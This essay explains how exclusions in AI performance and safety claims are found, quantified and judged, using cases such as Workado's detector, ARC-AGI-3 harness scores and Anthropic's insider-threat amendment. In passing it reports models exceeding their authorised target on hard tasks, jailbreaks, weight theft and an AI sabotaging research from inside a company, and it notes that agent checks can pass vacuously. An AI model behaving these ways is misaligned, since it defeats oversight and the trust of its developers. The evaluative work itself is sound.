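# Exclusions in guarantees about AI competence and safety: how to find, test and judge them

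## What an exclusion does to a guarantee

A guarantee about an AI system is any public claim that the system performs to a stated level, such as a legal requirement, a published test score or a company's commitment. Almost every guarantee has exclusions, which are conditions that remove some cases from the claim, so that failures in those cases do not count against it. For instance, a carmaker may promise safe automated driving on motorways in dry weather. A trip on a dry motorway is then a covered case, while a trip down a snowy village street is an excluded case, and a crash there does not break the promise. An evaluator who wants to know how often a system fails its users has to look at both kinds of case, because the headline figure describes only the covered ones.

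Workado, a company in Arizona, sold a tool for judging whether a person or an AI wrote a piece of text, and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. In its August 2025 complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, traced that figure to a test on academic writing by students in Norway. The students had built the tool's model for an undergraduate thesis and trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado's customers typically submitted marketing copy and other plain prose. On non-academic text, the students' best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model caught only 53.2% of the AI-written passages. (The FTC's announcement of the case in April 2025 gave 53% as the accuracy on general text, but the complaint's two separate figures are more exact.) The advertised claim would have been fair if Workado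 had added "on academic text". The FTC's final order bars the company from making claims about a detector's effectiveness unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them.

LexisNexis, a legal publisher, did state its condition, in the single word "linked". *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), the preprint of a test of legal research tools by Stanford researchers, quotes the company's advertisement that its research assistant, Lexis+ AI, delivers "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". (A hallucination is a falsehood that a language model presents as fact.) The company replied in *Stanford study finds Lexis+ AI provides accurate responses* that its promise was "not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". The promise doesn't cover citations without a link, which LexisNexis told users to check themselves.

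The promise doesn't cover the rest of the answer either. The published version of *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) counted a response as hallucinated if it contained incorrect information or wrongly asserted that a source supported a statement. By that measure, the legal tools it tested hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of queries. One Lexis+ AI answer applied the abortion-law standard from the *Casey* decision, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. *Casey* is a real decision and a link to it would work, so on a narrow reading the answer doesn't break the promise, although a lawyer who relied on it would have the law wrong.

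### The conditional form

Written out in full, both claims have the form *if the conditions hold, the system performs to the stated level*. Guarantees in general have this form, so a company can make one stronger either by improving the system or by narrowing the conditions until its existing system is good enough.

Narrowing the conditions that a guarantee covers is often legitimate engineering. According to the University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, a page of guidance on the safety of autonomous systems, a developer has to show that a vehicle drives safely within defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. A developer who cannot show enough safety within the conditions may need to restrict them further. But the resulting safety claim may be worded exactly as it would be if the vehicle had become better at driving.

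Automated driving shows how much the conditions can matter. *J3016* (2021), published by the engineering association SAE International, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 3 the system does all of the driving under set conditions, but a person must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4 no such person is needed, because the vehicle can bring itself to a safe stop. Airport shuttles have operated at Level 4 for decades, on fixed courses behind physical barriers, sheltered from weather and traffic. *J3016* describes the technological bar as significantly higher for a Level 3 car on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather. Because the lower level can be harder to achieve, SAE International says that an accurate description of a feature at Levels 1 to 4 needs both its level and its conditions.

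Even Level 5, the strongest claim in SAE International's vocabulary, has an exclusion, although SAE defines it as unconditional. According to a note to the definition, "unconditional" means that the vehicle can operate anywhere on the roads of its region of the world, in all conditions in which a typically skilled human driver could reasonably operate a conventional car. A white-out snowstorm, a flooded road or glare ice may still stop the trip. The vehicle would then pull over and wait for conditions to change, so the exclusion excuses it from completing the journey but not from stopping safely.

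### The vocabulary of conditions

Four terms recur wherever people write such conditions down.

Coverage is the share of cases, in real use or in a test, that a guarantee applies to. One of the legal tools in the Stanford study, Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI, gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of queries, meaning it refused, missed the question or cited nothing. A claim about its complete answers alone would therefore cover less than 40% of queries. Counting all queries or only complete answers changes the hallucination rate a good deal, though both rates can be correct. Magesh and colleagues report hallucinations as a share of all queries, and the rate was at least 17% for every tool. Since they count incomplete answers separately from hallucinated ones, at least two in five of this tool's complete answers must have contained a hallucination.

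The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which an automated driving system is designed to work. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that operates only inside a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. All the conditions have to hold at once, so the vehicle is outside its ODD after dusk, even on the base.

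A system's intended use is the purpose and the users its maker says it is for. The Norwegian students made their detector to find machine-generated academic text. Workado sold it for marketing copy, and also for text from Bard, Claude and GPT-4, although the students had trained it only on ChatGPT output. When a model passes from one organisation to another, the new one can repeat the accuracy figure but leave out the intended use.

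A threat model is the list of attackers and attacks that a safety claim covers. Suppose a developer tests its chatbot against people who type requests into the public website, and reports that it refuses to help with weapons. An attacker who obtains a copy of the model and retrains it to comply is outside that threat model, so their success would not contradict the report.

Exclusions fall into a few main kinds. Some set aside conditions that no human could handle, as SAE International does with the white-out snowstorm. The argument that a machine should not have to do what no person can is persuasive as long as the case really was beyond a person. Others set aside inputs that are out of scope, such as a road type outside the ODD or a language that a chatbot's maker does not support. The edge of the scope is usually roughly the edge of the system's ability, but SAE International adds in a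 footnote that an ODD may also reflect business considerations such as revenue potential.

Exclusions for adversarial use remove from the guarantee cases in which somebody deliberately tried to make the system fail. The maker argues that the attacker is to blame for these failures. That may well be right, but it doesn't affect how often attacks succeed.

The remaining kind is the post hoc exclusion, the removal of a case after its result is known. Suppose the organisers of a test remove a question because its answer key was ambiguous, but noticed the ambiguity only when a model got the question wrong. They may be right about the key, but if they look for faults only in the questions the model failed, every removal raises the score, and equally ambiguous questions that the model happened to get right stay in.

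### The arithmetic

The effect of an exclusion on the overall result follows from a weighted average. Let *c* be the coverage, *f*_in the failure rate in covered cases and *f*_out the failure rate in excluded cases. Then:

overall failure rate = *c* × *f*_in + (1 − *c*) × *f*_out

Suppose a system's maker guarantees a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 under conditions that hold in 98% of use. In the excluded 2%, the system fails 1 time in 20. The covered cases contribute 0.98 × 0.0001 = 0.000098 to the overall failure rate, and the excluded cases contribute 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. The total is 0.001098, or about 11 failures in every 10,000 uses. That is about eleven times the guaranteed rate, and about 91% of the failures occur in the excluded 2% of use.

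The maker has stated nothing false, but it has improved its headline figure from 11 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000 without changing the system.

If engineers make the system in this example ten times more reliable in covered cases, the headline failure rate improves to 1 in 100,000, but the overall rate falls only from about 11 to about 10 in 10,000. If they instead halve the failures in excluded cases, the overall rate drops to about 6 in 10,000 and the headline rate stays the same. A team that targets the headline rate will therefore work on the wrong cases. With 98% coverage, the excluded cases produce more failures than the covered ones once their failure rate is more than 49 times as high. Here that means about 1 in 200, which is a plausible rate for cases that somebody excluded because they were hard.

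Workado's detector shows the opposite situation, in which the exclusion covers most of the use. Its error rate was 1.7% on academic text and, in the students' best result, 25.5% on other text. Nobody has published what share of the submissions was academic. If it was a tenth, the formula gives 0.1 × 1.7% + 0.9 × 25.5%, or an overall error rate of about 23%. The advertised figure would then have almost no effect on the overall rate.

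The formula works only if *c* is in the same unit as the failure rates, since 2% of a car's trips may be a much larger share of its hours on the road. People seldom test what they have excluded, so *f*_out is often unknown, and an evaluator can then only put bounds on the overall rate.

It also matters whether the system enforces its own conditions. SAE International expects features at Levels 3 and 4 to monitor their ODD limits and prevent operation outside them. If a car prevents self-driving in snow, failures on snowy trips no longer count as the self-driving feature's, and *f*_out becomes the failure rate of whatever happens instead, such as a person taking the wheel or the car standing at the roadside. That rate may be low or high. Workado, by contrast, promoted its detector for the text on which the model did badly, so its users were exposed to the full *f*_out.

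### The vacuous guarantee

As coverage shrinks towards zero, a guarantee becomes easier to satisfy and less informative. At zero, it is true whatever the system does. A guarantee is vacuous if it is true only because its conditions are rarely or never met. For example, a legal research tool that never attached links to its citations would satisfy a guarantee about linked citations.

Engineers who verify computer chips have dealt with this problem since the 1990s. They use a model checker, a program that proves whether a design satisfies a specification in every situation the design can reach. The specification might be, for example, "whenever a request arrives, a grant follows". If a mistake in the design prevents any request from arriving, this specification passes, but so would "whenever a request arrives, no grant follows". The standard test uses this kind of substitution. A specification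 is vacuous in one of its parts if an engineer can replace that part with anything else without changing the result.

Ilan Beer, Shoham Ben-David, Cindy Eisner and Yoav Rodeh, at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa, reported in 1997 that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. These passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment. The figure comes from one laboratory's experience with hardware, so applying it to claims about AI would be a mistake. But it does show that specialists writing precise conditions in a formal language got many of them wrong in a way that looked like success.

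Ben-David later qualified the second half of that report in *Vacuity in practice* (Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, 2015), which acknowledges that some definitions of vacuity are broad enough to flag passes that engineers do not regard as a problem. The team therefore isolated a narrower type, in which the "if" part of the specification never comes true. In their experience this type always indicates a fault, and checking for it added negligible running time. This narrower test is the natural one for evaluators of AI claims to borrow. They would check how often the stated conditions occurred before asking how well the system did under them.

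Vacuity checks are now standard in commercial model checkers. AI agents have nothing comparable, according to *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on the software that runs such agents and decides when their work is finished. That software commonly approves work by running a command or a suite of tests, and no automatic tool establishes whether the check constrained anything. The simplest example of a check that constrains nothing would be a test suite that reports no failures because it ran no tests.

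A good guarantee can still have exclusions. A failure rate is measured on a particular set of cases, so it is good evidence about similar cases and weak evidence about others. Some situations are too hard for any driver or doctor. A company that had to answer for every conceivable use, including deliberate sabotage, could promise very little, and its users would lose useful information, such as that a system is reliable in daylight on a known route. LexisNexis had good reason to write that no generative AI tool could deliver 100% accuracy, but its users still needed to know how many of their citations would come with a link.

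## Finding the exclusions and restating the claim

The first step of an audit is to collect every document that qualifies the claim. LexisNexis put its condition, the word "linked", in the advertisement itself, but many headlines state no conditions. In *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of a model released in September 2026, OpenAI wrote that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI agent can work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game by playing it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, published two scores for Astra on launch day, 99.9% and 62.7%. The two runs used different software around the model, a condition that OpenAI's sentence leaves out.

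### The documents to collect

Footnotes and chart notes tend to contain the conditions of measurement, such as cost limits and the treatment of unfinished tests, but they also go out of date. According to a note on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the leaderboard shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. ARC Prize's analysis of the launch results, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, reports that Astra's runs cost between $17,332 and $49,791, so the note, read literally, would exclude all of them.

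Evaluators can look in a methods appendix for the choice of questions, the settings and the rules for dropping data. ARC Prize found that Astra, in the more favourable setup, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it, so people who failed don't count. This exclusion probably makes the comparison harder for the model, but an evaluator should still record it because the aim at this stage is a complete list.

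A model card is a developer's description of a model's uses, performance and limits. It should identify the version tested and the intended users. It is a less reliable source on how the developer tested the model. Researchers at Meta complain in their proposal *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) that model cards include performance figures but offer no structured way to record how the developer obtained them.

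Instructions for use matter most for medical devices. The instructions for an eye-screening system might restrict it to adults with diabetes photographed with one model of camera, while the brochure mentions only "patients".

Incident-reporting rules determine which failures become public after release. Suppose a rule requires carmakers to report a crash only if the automated system was driving within a few seconds of the impact. If the system hands control to the driver earlier than that, the crash is not counted. A carmaker that cites its low number of reported crashes is therefore making a claim that contains this exclusion, even though a regulator wrote it.

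Terms of service contain the broadest exclusions. The Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023) examined the terms of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection. All five supplied their services "as is", disclaimed warranties of quality, reliability and accuracy, and refused liability for most types of damages. The paper's table shows four of them capping their liability at $200 or less, or at the price the customer had paid, though its text attributes a cap to all five. Anthropic's terms went furthest in shifting costs to customers, requiring businesses that used its models through its programming interface to compensate it for essentially any claim connected with that use, even if they had kept to the terms.

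Those terms are from October 2023, and any of the five companies may have changed them since. The Future of Life Institute notes that consumer law in some countries overrides such disclaimers, though this is less likely in contracts between businesses. The clauses mean that a customer probably can't enforce an advertised accuracy figure under the contract, but they aren't evidence that the models worked badly. A regulator may still act on the advertisement, as the FTC did with Workado.

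### Sorting the exclusions

With the documents in hand, the evaluator can sort the exclusions by what they remove.

| What the exclusion removes | Example | What the evaluator needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Marketing copy, for a detector that its makers tested on academic text | How much of real input is of this type |
| Conditions | Snow, for a car designed for dry roads | How often the condition occurs |
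| People | Children, for a screening system meant for adults | Who uses the system in practice |
| Events | Crashes that follow a handover to the driver | How long after the handover the maker stops counting |
| Kinds of harm | A customer's lost profits, under many terms of service | Who bears the loss |
| System versions | The model as the developer updated it after the test | Whether anyone repeated the test |

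Each row requires different data. An exclusion of inputs requires a sample of what users submit, while an exclusion of versions requires only a release history. Some exclusions could go in more than one row. "Misuse" may exclude people (attackers), inputs (harmful requests) or events (successful attacks), depending on the wording. For example, Anthropic excludes some insiders from the attackers its security measures must stop, which is an exclusion of people. Empty rows are worth rechecking. If no document mentions versions, the search has probably missed something, because nearly every test result is for one version of a system.

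The evaluator then rewrites the claim as one sentence, with a clause for each exclusion and the word "unstated" wherever a condition is missing. If anyone has measured the result in the excluded cases, the sentence should include that number too.

A claim needs to describe its subject as carefully as its conditions. In *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) ask what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. Their example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions on which experts with PhDs score only 65%. They find that a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It gives little support for claims of general graduate-level reasoning, because the benchmark has no open-ended questions and covers only those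 three sciences. A developer who writes "reasoning" when the test supports "multiple-choice science questions" has removed these exclusions from the claim without extending the test.

### A worked restatement: GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026. *Results*, ARC Prize's table of scores by model, lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00% on ARC-AGI-3, dated 17 November. The row covers two models, Astra and Sol, and the table has no column for the test setup, so an evaluator has to look elsewhere for the conditions. In *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on the organisation's end-of-year results, Faisal (2026) attributes the 100% to Astra running with a "provider adapter" and gives its score on the standard setup as 70.3%.

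Both setups are harnesses, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its moves. ARC Prize describes them in its analysis of the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The Standard harness is minimal and identical for every company's models. It supplies all the information needed to solve each game, but the model must decide what to carry forward in visible notes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work.

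Reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model thinks before it acts, is another condition. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of it. With the adapter, the setting made little difference, and scores stayed between 96.7% and 99.9%. On the standard harness they ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, so a score there means little without its effort level. The two published headline figures came from different levels, 99.9% from "high" and 62.7% from "max". The standard score at "high" was 54.8%, so the gap at that level is 45 points instead of 37.

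The games themselves limit the claim as well. ARC Prize points out that their mechanics are deterministic and their goals closed-ended, unlike most of the real world. With all of this included, the claim about GPT-6.2 Astra becomes:

> GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games with deterministic rules and closed-ended goals, when the software around it preserved its reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. It scored 70.3% when it could carry forward only its own notes. The level of reasoning effort is unstated for both scores.

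Both numbers are defensible. In July, OpenAI argued for the adapted setup in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, on the grounds that commercial developers fit the harness to each model's features. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize replied that a standard approach without provider-specific settings keeps the comparison fair. By September it had decided to publish both results with clear labels, because they measure different things. The adapted result is closer to what customers will get if they build on OpenAI's tools with these features switched on, while the standard result is more useful for comparing companies under equal conditions.

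The setup also affects which model leads. In ARC Prize's table, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 97.72%, below GPT-6.2. Faisal reports that Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup with 81.2%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon falls from 97.5% to 49.8%.

Comparisons over time have the same problem. The table's ARC-AGI-3 column lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78%, its score on the official harness, and GPT-6 at 99.95% less than two months later. Part of this jump comes from the change of harness. On the official harness alone, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

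### Results with and without safeguards

A claim about safety also needs to state whether the tester ran the model with its safeguards on. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, argues that developers should always report results both with and without safeguards. Testing with safeguards measures whether the model refuses dangerous requests in normal use, while testing without them measures what the model could do for an attacker who gets past them, for instance by stealing the model and retraining it.

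To demonstrate the difference, Bowen and colleagues tested four long-outdated models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated what the models could do without them by asking questions on hazardous chemistry that were mild enough not to trigger a refusal. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% correctly, against 55% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The team then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. GPT-4o complied with 50% of them, while o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with fewer than 15%. On the second test alone, o1 and Claude look about equally safe. Together, the results show that o1's safety depended more on its safeguards, so the claim "o1 refuses most dangerous requests" needs the condition "as long as OpenAI controls the model".

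In the same survey, few developers reported results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI did so for o1. For Gemini 1.5, Google reported only results with safeguards, and Anthropic reported only the capabilities of "low-refusal" versions of Claude, without clearly defining the term.

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra has a sentence that is hard to restate because it attaches a condition to only one of the two models it compares. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and Astra did so 0% of the time. If both models were tested without those safeguards, the whole improvement comes from the new model. If Astra had safeguards, they may account for some of the improvement.

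### What authors disclose

An evaluator would have less searching to do if authors recorded these conditions in one place, as two recent proposals recommend. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines descriptions of benchmarks, records of test runs and data about models into one record. The record covers the goals of a test and what it measures, the protocol, any questions held back from the public, the settings of each run and the arrangements for maintenance. Each score also has a path of up to five levels. For example, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" names only the family of benchmarks, while the full path shows that the score is accuracy (the metric) on advanced maths (the split) in MATH-500 (the benchmark), within a composite by the testing firm Artificial Analysis and the wider MATH family.

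Reuel and colleagues applied the scheme to about 102,000 published results. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported a result, the outside parties gave 16.6% of these settings and the developers 0.0%. Some of the missing settings may appear in the original reports but not in the databases. Independent checks were also rare, since 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had results from only one party. When several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the team's 5% threshold in about half of the cases.

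Eval Factsheets describe a test independently of the model being tested. Bordes and colleagues wrote 27 questions in five sections, covering who made the test and when, what it measures, where its data come from, how it is scored, and how reliable it is. The entry on known limitations is the most useful for finding exclusions. The sample factsheet for HumanEval, a programming test, describes it as limited to 164 Python problems and unsuitable for judging production code because it doesn't test style, documentation or security. The sample for MT-Bench, a test of conversation, rules out using it to assess safety because it doesn't check for harmful outputs, so a developer who cited MT-Bench as evidence of safety would be contradicting the factsheet.

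A factsheet for ARC-AGI-3 could describe both harnesses, but only a record of the run would show which one produced the 100% score. An evaluator therefore needs both documents. Neither is mandatory, although Salaudeen and colleagues would require developers in critical fields such as healthcare to state which claims their tests support.

Company safety frameworks are policies in which AI developers set out how they will manage catastrophic risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI (2025), scores twelve of these frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives each company a score on each criterion, with supporting quotations, reasoning and suggestions for improvement. One criterion is whether "exclusions are clearly justified and documented". On this view,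 a company that covers biological weapons and cyberattacks but leaves out other known risks should explain why.

Anthropic had the highest overall score (34%) and Cohere the lowest (8%), with a median of 18%. On risk identification, the part of the study that deals with exclusions, the median was 16%, and a company that matched the best company on each criterion would have scored 47%.

Companies lost marks mainly for vagueness. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and their thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable definition. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development. Companies scored higher when they gave details. For example, Anthropic got 75% for documenting a role similar to an executive risk officer, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft each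 got 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring involves judgement, and that they graded whether commitments were written down, not how good they were or whether companies keep them. A company could therefore score well by carefully documenting a bad exclusion. Written commitments may still come to matter in law, because California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. What counts as a violation remains unclear, but a developer can hardly violate a commitment in a case that its framework excludes.

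### How the search fails

Some exclusions are never written down. Most of the companies in the SaferAI study scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. Their frameworks concentrate on a fixed list of categories, so a risk outside the list is excluded even though no sentence says so. Since reading more documents won't reveal these exclusions, the evaluator has to list the cases a user would expect the claim to cover and ask the maker whether a failure in each one would count against the claim.

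Undefined words are another difficulty. If a maker guarantees a result "in typical use", it can decide after a failure that the use was not typical. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra the world's most "aligned" model, and *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the release, asks how the company defines the word and why it ranks Astra above Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises "professional outputs that match industry standards" in a heading, and an evaluator would need to know which industries and standards before counting anything as a failure. Where the maker gives no definition, it helps to write the restated claim twice, once with the narrowest plausible reading of the word and once with the broadest. If the evidence supports only the narrow version, the headline should not use the word without a definition.

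Exclusions are hardest to add up when they are spread over several documents. Suppose a medical system's instructions for use, a footnote to its accuracy figure, and its incident-reporting rules each exclude 10% of cases. The claim still covers 90% of cases if all three exclude the same ones, but only 70% if none of the exclusions overlap. Someone who reads only one of the documents will arrive at 90% either way.

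## Establishing who set an exclusion and when

After listing the exclusions, an evaluator has to find out who set each one and when, because the same wording can deserve different amounts of trust. If an independent committee ruled out flooded roads years before anyone built the car, the exclusion is almost no evidence about that car. If the carmaker added it a week before the safety assessment was due, the company may well have known about a problem. The evaluator can use this history to decide how closely to examine an exclusion, but not to settle whether it is justified, since a company's late exclusion can be reasonable and an early one from a committee can still be bad.

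### Who decides

| Who decides | Example | What they know | What they gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Anthropic leaves some insiders out of a security standard | The most about the system, including unpublished failures | A stronger headline and fewer ways to break a promise |
| Standards body | SAE International lets a Level 5 car stop in a white-out | Practice across an industry, but little about any one product | Wide adoption, which depends on the industry's consent |
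| Regulator or legislature | The EU exempts some AI systems used in sensitive fields from its strictest rules | What companies have to report | Rules that a limited staff can enforce |
| Outside evaluator | ARC Prize rules out company-specific settings on its standard harness | What they can test, plus what the developer shows them | Reputation, and often continued access |
| Court | A judge refuses to enforce a disclaimer that consumer law forbids | The evidence in one dispute, usually after the harm | Nothing from sales of the system |

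The developer usually knows most about where a system fails and also gains most from excluding those cases from the guarantee. Giving the decision to somebody else removes the motive but loses much of the knowledge, so in most real arrangements more than one party shapes the decision. A regulator may copy a definition from a standards body, or let a manufacturer help define the "careful driver" whose performance its car has to match. The evaluator should try to find out who chose the wording, since it may not have been the body that published it.

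### Four questions to ask

1. Who wrote the exclusion?
2. Did they fix it before testing?
3. Who can change it?
4. Who rules on doubtful cases?

For the second question, the date that matters is when the author could first have seen a result that the exclusion affects, which is often not the publication date. A company that publishes an exclusion a week before launch may have been testing the product for months.

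Changing an exclusion is normal, and a company like Waymo has to be able to change where its cars operate. The evaluator needs the old wording, the date of the change and a reason for it, and needs to know whether anyone has restated the earlier results under the new wording.

Who rules on doubtful cases matters most when an exclusion contains an undefined word, such as "typical" or "sophisticated".

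### Anthropic's insider exclusion

Anthropic's safety framework is voluntary, and the company has revised it several times. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) sorts protections into levels called AI Safety Level (ASL) Standards. All the company's models had to meet ASL-2. A model needed ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or if Anthropic couldn't show that the model was far enough below that capability.

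The ASL-3 Security Standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the company's safeguards. The word "most" excludes some attackers, and Anthropic specified which in a threat model. Terrorist organisations, criminal hackers, corporate espionage teams and internal employees are in scope. State programmes that specifically target Anthropic are out of scope, along with roughly ten other groups that have state-level resources.

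A footnote qualifies "internal employees". In version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised to "mitigate most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, it promised to mitigate "basic insider risk" and excluded "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders". Eight days later, it activated the standard for a new model, Claude Opus 4.

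Despite the name, the footnote defines a sophisticated insider by access, not skill. A sophisticated insider has persistent access to "systems that process model weights" or can request time-limited access, so even a careless engineer with standing access qualifies. A basic insider has neither persistent nor time-limited access. The definitions overlap, since an employee who could request access but hasn't done so fits both. The main text still lists internal employees as in scope, so anyone who skips the footnote would think the promise covers all of them.

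An excluded insider may still face strong protections. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a rule that any employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval for access that then expires. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which makes it harder to copy such large files unnoticed. Both measures would hinder a sophisticated insider. In its launch announcement, Anthropic also said it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insider threats. So the amendment may have had little effect on security that week, but it changed which thefts would count as a failure to meet the standard.

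### The reasons and the criticism

Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog. For weapons, Anthropic's main concern was many people using an unguarded model. That was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, than through theft. Few employees would be able to steal the model, so they added little to the risk. The ASL-3 Security Standard also applies to models that can fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. For those models, the company was mostly worried about a model sabotaging its work from inside Anthropic, which doesn't require theft.

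Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, criticised the size of the change and its timing. Anthropic hadn't said how many employees could get access or what counted as a system that processes weights. Greenblatt thought a large share of the technical staff could be outside the standard if the phrase covers every way of working with the weights except through a tightly restricted interface.

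That would weaken the promise about attackers who are still in scope. Criminal groups typically break in by taking over an employee's account. If Anthropic can't stop an employee from stealing the weights, it's hard to see how it could be highly protected against a criminal who has that employee's credentials. This seems to me the most serious objection, because it doesn't depend on guessing anyone's motives. Two-party approval helps, but how much depends on how carefully the second person checks.

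Greenblatt also disputed the reasons in the changelog, arguing that people might steal a valuable model for commercial purposes and that it could then spread to people who want weapons. A stolen model that automates research could also speed up a less careful developer. And the standard has to be good enough for every model up to the next threshold, which Anthropic set at a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Greenblatt had some sympathy for the view that theft matters little at the weapons threshold, but much less for the same view about AI research.

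Anthropic changed the wording days before launch, which raised the suspicion that its security met the new wording but not the old. The policy required ASL-3 protections, or adequate interim measures, as soon as Anthropic found that it couldn't rule out needing those protections. Anthropic might therefore have been out of compliance before 14 May.

Greenblatt allowed for innocent explanations:

- Anthropic may have had measures that met the old wording for a short time but were too costly to keep up.
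- An extra security check, which the policy didn't require, may have found a weakness late on, and the company may have put temporary protections in place until it changed the policy.
- It was technically possible that Anthropic had decided Opus 4 needed ASL-3 only after the amendment. Greenblatt hoped this was wrong, because it would mean the company made the decision barely a week before release, and delaying tests until the bar was lower would be especially bad.

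Some of Anthropic's account fits an innocent explanation. The company says it decided to prepare ASL-3 protections after launching its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and applied them to Opus 4 as a precaution while still studying whether the model needed them. But a company can take precautions early and still find in May that it can't meet one line of its standard. The published policies don't give the date on which Anthropic concluded that it couldn't rule out ASL-3, or the results of any security assessment against the old footnote. An evaluator would need both to tell which explanation is right.

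Greenblatt didn't think the episode was very dangerous in itself, and thought most other companies' policies were worse. Greenblatt mainly objected that outsiders had to take compliance on trust.

### Who could change it and who interprets it

The policy is fairly clear on the other two questions. Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, propose changes. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body. Anthropic must also publish each new version before it takes effect and record what changed.

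In Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a news report on the Opus 4 launch, a spokesperson cited this procedure to dispute the idea that the company could update its commitments at any time. The procedure does constrain Anthropic, and critics could find the May amendment because the company had published it. But everyone with a vote belongs to the company, and Anthropic also judges its own compliance. Version 2.2 provides for an outside review about once a year, but only of whether the company followed its procedures.

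The short summaries of changes are less reliable than the full record. On its page of past versions, Anthropic (2026) calls the May 2025 amendment "a minor revision", though it states what the footnote now excludes. The summary for version 2.1 omits a larger change. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, including the tests that would give early warning, by the time it reached ASL-3. Version 2.1 dropped the commitment to define those tests. The summary mentions only a new commitment to re-evaluate thresholds, but the changelog inside the policy reports that the earlier commitment was dropped and gives a reason. An evaluator should therefore compare the full texts of the two versions, or read the marked-up comparison if the company supplies one.

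An earlier change also followed a missed requirement. In October 2024, Anthropic itself disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month interval allowed by its policy. The new policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic said the shorter interval had led to rushed tests, which is plausible. But a reader who saw only the new policy would not know that the company had missed the old deadline.

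The Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive settles any unintentional ambiguity until the next update. The word "insider" was one such ambiguity. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic had promised to resist corporate espionage teams, including those at the companies whose data centres hold its model weights, but doubted that it could.

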